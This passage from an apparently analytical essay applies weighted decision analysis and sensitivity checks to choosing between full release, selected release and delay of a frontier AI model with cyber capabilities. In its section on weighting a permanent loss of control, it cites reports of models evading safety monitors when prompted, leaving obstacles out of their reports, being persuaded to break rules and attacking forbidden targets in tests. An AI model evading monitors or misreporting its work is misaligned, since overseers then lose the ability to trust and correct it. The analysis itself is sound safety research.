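Delay: 0.04 + 0.4 + 12 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 14.64

Selected release ranks first, followed by full release and then delay. Minimising expected deaths would instead rank delay first, with 20 expected deaths, then selected release with 50 and full release with 200.

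The 30 extra deaths under selected release add only 0.06 points, while the extra benefits are worth 7 points. Raising the value of a death, as a committee member might want to do, barely changes the result. With the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death, the totals are 13.0, 11.1 and 14.7. The totals for delay and selected release would be equal only if a death were as bad as $600 million of damage.

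The committee has also kept permanent outcomes in the sum instead of giving them separate branches. If the expected losses on the last two attributes come entirely from level 4, leaving out the ordinary losses in the permanent outcomes would lower every total by about 0.7 points without changing the order.

### How far each weight can move

The next table varies the points for one attribute at a time and leaves the others alone.

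| Attribute | Points used | Selected release is best between | Best option below that range | Best option above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 0 and 1,200 | – | Delay |
| Economic damage | 20 | 11.8 and 79 | Full release | Delay |
| Benefits forgone | 20 | 9.9 and 27.2 | Delay | Full release |
| Job loss | 10 | 1 and 54 | Full release | Delay |
| Concentration of power | 30 | 0 and 90 | – | Full release |
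| Lost ability to correct AI systems | 100 | 0 and 808 | – | Delay |

If concentration of power gets 90 points, full release and selected release tie at 15.9. Above 90 points, even this cautious committee would choose full release, because the forecasts give it an expected loss of only 0.05 on power, compared with 0.08 for selected release. Delay has the same expected loss on power as full release, so extra weight on power doesn't help it catch up.

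The committee could also improve selected release. In November, OpenAI extended early access to Astra to more organisations and to individual security researchers, and created a separate group for people who defend critical infrastructure. If similar steps lowered the loss on power from 0.08 to 0.05, full release would not come out ahead at any weight on power. Wider access might increase misuse, so the forecasters would have to revise the misuse figures too.

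The result is most sensitive to the forgone benefits. Full release ranks first if they get more than 27.2 points, only 36 per cent above the committee's 20. An error in the forecast could also change the result. At 20 points, selected release and full release tie if selected release forgoes $34 billion instead of the forecast $25 billion.

This is another reason to get the estimate of benefits from independent forecasters. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which could bias its own estimate. But a developer may also admit drawbacks. When OpenAI explained GPT-6.2's limits, it acknowledged that its new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). An independent forecaster could start from that admission and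 ask security firms how many repairs they had to postpone.

Changing one weight at a time can also make a result look more robust than it is. Suppose a member raises forgone benefits from 20 points to 24 and lowers economic damage from 20 to 16. Both weights stay well inside their ranges in the table, but full release now scores 11.70 and selected release 11.78, so full release narrowly ranks first. The committee should therefore run the calculation with each member's complete set of points as well as varying one weight at a time.

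### Whether 50,000 deaths is enough for a permanent loss

Delay would tie with selected release if the committee gave losing the ability to correct AI systems 808 points instead of 100. People's views about permanent outcomes can easily differ by a factor of eight, or of a thousand, so this large margin doesn't make the result secure.

Since 10,000 deaths get 20 points, each point is equivalent to 500 deaths. The committee's 100 points for level 4 are therefore equivalent to 50,000 deaths, and the tie occurs at about 404,000 deaths.

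Some members could defend 50,000. The 100 points don't have to cover deaths and economic damage within the five years, which count elsewhere. Level 4 may also be temporary, because observers rate it after five years. If a member thinks half of the level 4 cases would end soon afterwards and do little further harm, her 100 points would imply that a permanent loss is as bad as 100,000 deaths.

Even so, the figure looks too low. Spread across eight billion people, 50,000 deaths are a 1-in-160,000 risk for each. Valuing each death at $10 million gives a total of $500 billion, or about $63 for everyone alive. Few people would sell their society's power to change or switch off its AI systems for a one-time payment of $63, and later generations would get no payment.

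The tie at 808 points corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 20,000, or $505 per person. A member who expects the systems to treat people well, and who cares only about how well people live, might think $505 is too much. A member who thinks people should be able to change the systems that govern them would probably ask for far more, and given these forecasts, should vote for delay.

The outcome could therefore depend on who sets this weight. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 but argued that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. The example lends some support to that argument, because a developer could choose 100 points and a legislature 1,000, and no test of the model would show which was right.

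Full release falls behind delay at a much lower weight, once the lost ability to correct AI systems gets more than 216 points, equivalent to 108,000 deaths. So members who agree only that 100 points is much too low may still agree to rule out full release.

A high weight also makes the decision more sensitive to errors in the forecasts. Selected release is forecast to add half a percentage point of risk compared with delay. If its loss is actually 0.0075, the difference is only a quarter of a point, and the weight at which the two options tie rises from 808 points to 1,616.

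Even half a percentage point would be hard to estimate from the evidence on Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That suggests a lower risk, but Astra was also better at controlling the reasoning that monitors read and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to, which suggests a higher one.

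OpenAI's test of its security model has the same limitation. The test gives the model a difficult task surrounded by easy targets that it must not attack. Riley reports that, without added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for an earlier model. This is a clear improvement, but nobody knows how to convert a rate per test run into a five-year chance of permanently losing control.

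Delay doesn't guarantee a safer model either. Before it expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor that can stop a model's tasks. Such improvements might justify a lower risk estimate under delay. But Infobae also reports that the GPT-6.2 models left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and were easier to persuade to break their rules in early tests. OpenAI then adjusted the settings for refusals. Before a committee accepts a forecast that delay halves the risk, it should ask what the developer will do with the six months.

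A committee that also limited the chance of level 4 might reject all three options. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 and the expected losses came entirely from level 4, even delay would carry five times the permitted chance. The developer would then have to propose another option, such as a longer delay that ends only when outside evaluators confirm specific repairs.

### Checking the simplifications

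*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends looking for the simplifications in a safety argument and checking whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The committee can apply the same check here because it knows how far apart the totals are.

Selected release beats full release by 1.8 points, which is equivalent to 900 deaths, so the two would tie if full release saved 900 more lives within the five years. That is possible for a model that millions of people use for medical advice, so the committee can't ignore lives saved when it compares these two. It can more safely ignore them when it compares selected release with delay, because delay would have to save 1,770 more lives to catch up, and patients would wait longer for any treatment the model helped to find.

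Assuming that harm rises in a straight line with economic damage is a more serious problem. Suppose harm rises with the square of the damage instead. If full release is certain to cause $30 billion of damage and selected release $8 billion, the shares fall from 0.30 to 0.09 and from 0.08 to 0.0064. Full release then wins with the lower total, 8.7 against 9.6. If the figures instead represent a 30 per cent chance and an 8 per cent chance of losing the whole $100 billion, the totals are the same as under the straight line.

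The committee therefore can't apply the square rule to a forecast of $30 billion until it knows whether the forecasters expect many moderate frauds or a small chance of one enormous attack. The shape of the curve matters much less for deaths, because they contribute only 0.4 points to the total for full release. A curve that made small death tolls count for less could remove at most those 0.4 points.

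### Adding safety norms

Suppose a member says that the committee has forgotten safety norms. The committee adds an attribute worth 20 points, and forecasters put the expected loss at 0.30 for full release, 0.10 for selected release and 0 for delay. This adds 6 points, 2 points and nothing:

Full release: 12.9 + 6 = 18.9

Selected users: 11.1 + 2 = 13.1

Delay: 14.64 + 0 = 14.64

Selected release still ranks first, but full release and delay swap places. Whether this corrects the ranking or distorts it depends on what the members had in mind when they chose 20 points.

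It is a correction if they were thinking only of harm after the fifth year, which the forecasts leave out. If they also had earlier deaths in mind, those deaths count twice.

The analyst can translate the new points into deaths to make them easier to discuss. The 6 points added to full release are equivalent to 3,000 deaths, fifteen times the 200 expected within five years. A member who supports the 20 points should be able to explain why she expects so much harm after the fifth year, or what else she values about the norms.

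Members may find that their 20 points for norms include both harm already counted under other attributes and harm missing from them. Full release drops below delay only if more than 5.8 of those points represent missing harm. If 15 points repeat deaths that the forecasters have already counted, only 5 remain, and full release stays in second place with a total of 14.4, between selected release at 11.6 and delay at 14.64.

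The expected losses on norms need checking too. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the release echoed Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, and Anthropic reorganised its security programme into three levels of access in October. If developers now expect one another to restrict their most capable hacking models at first, full release would break that expectation, which supports giving full release the largest loss. These examples are weaker evidence for the size of that loss, because each company may have restricted access to protect itself from lawsuits or bad publicity, regardless of what its competitors did.

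Selected release ranks first unless norms get more than 35.4 points, so the committee could choose it without settling how much of the 20 points is double counting. The dispute would matter if selected release became impossible, for instance because a regulator barred companies from choosing who gets a critical capability. The committee's choice between full release and delay would then depend on whether at least 5.8 of the 20 points were not double counting.
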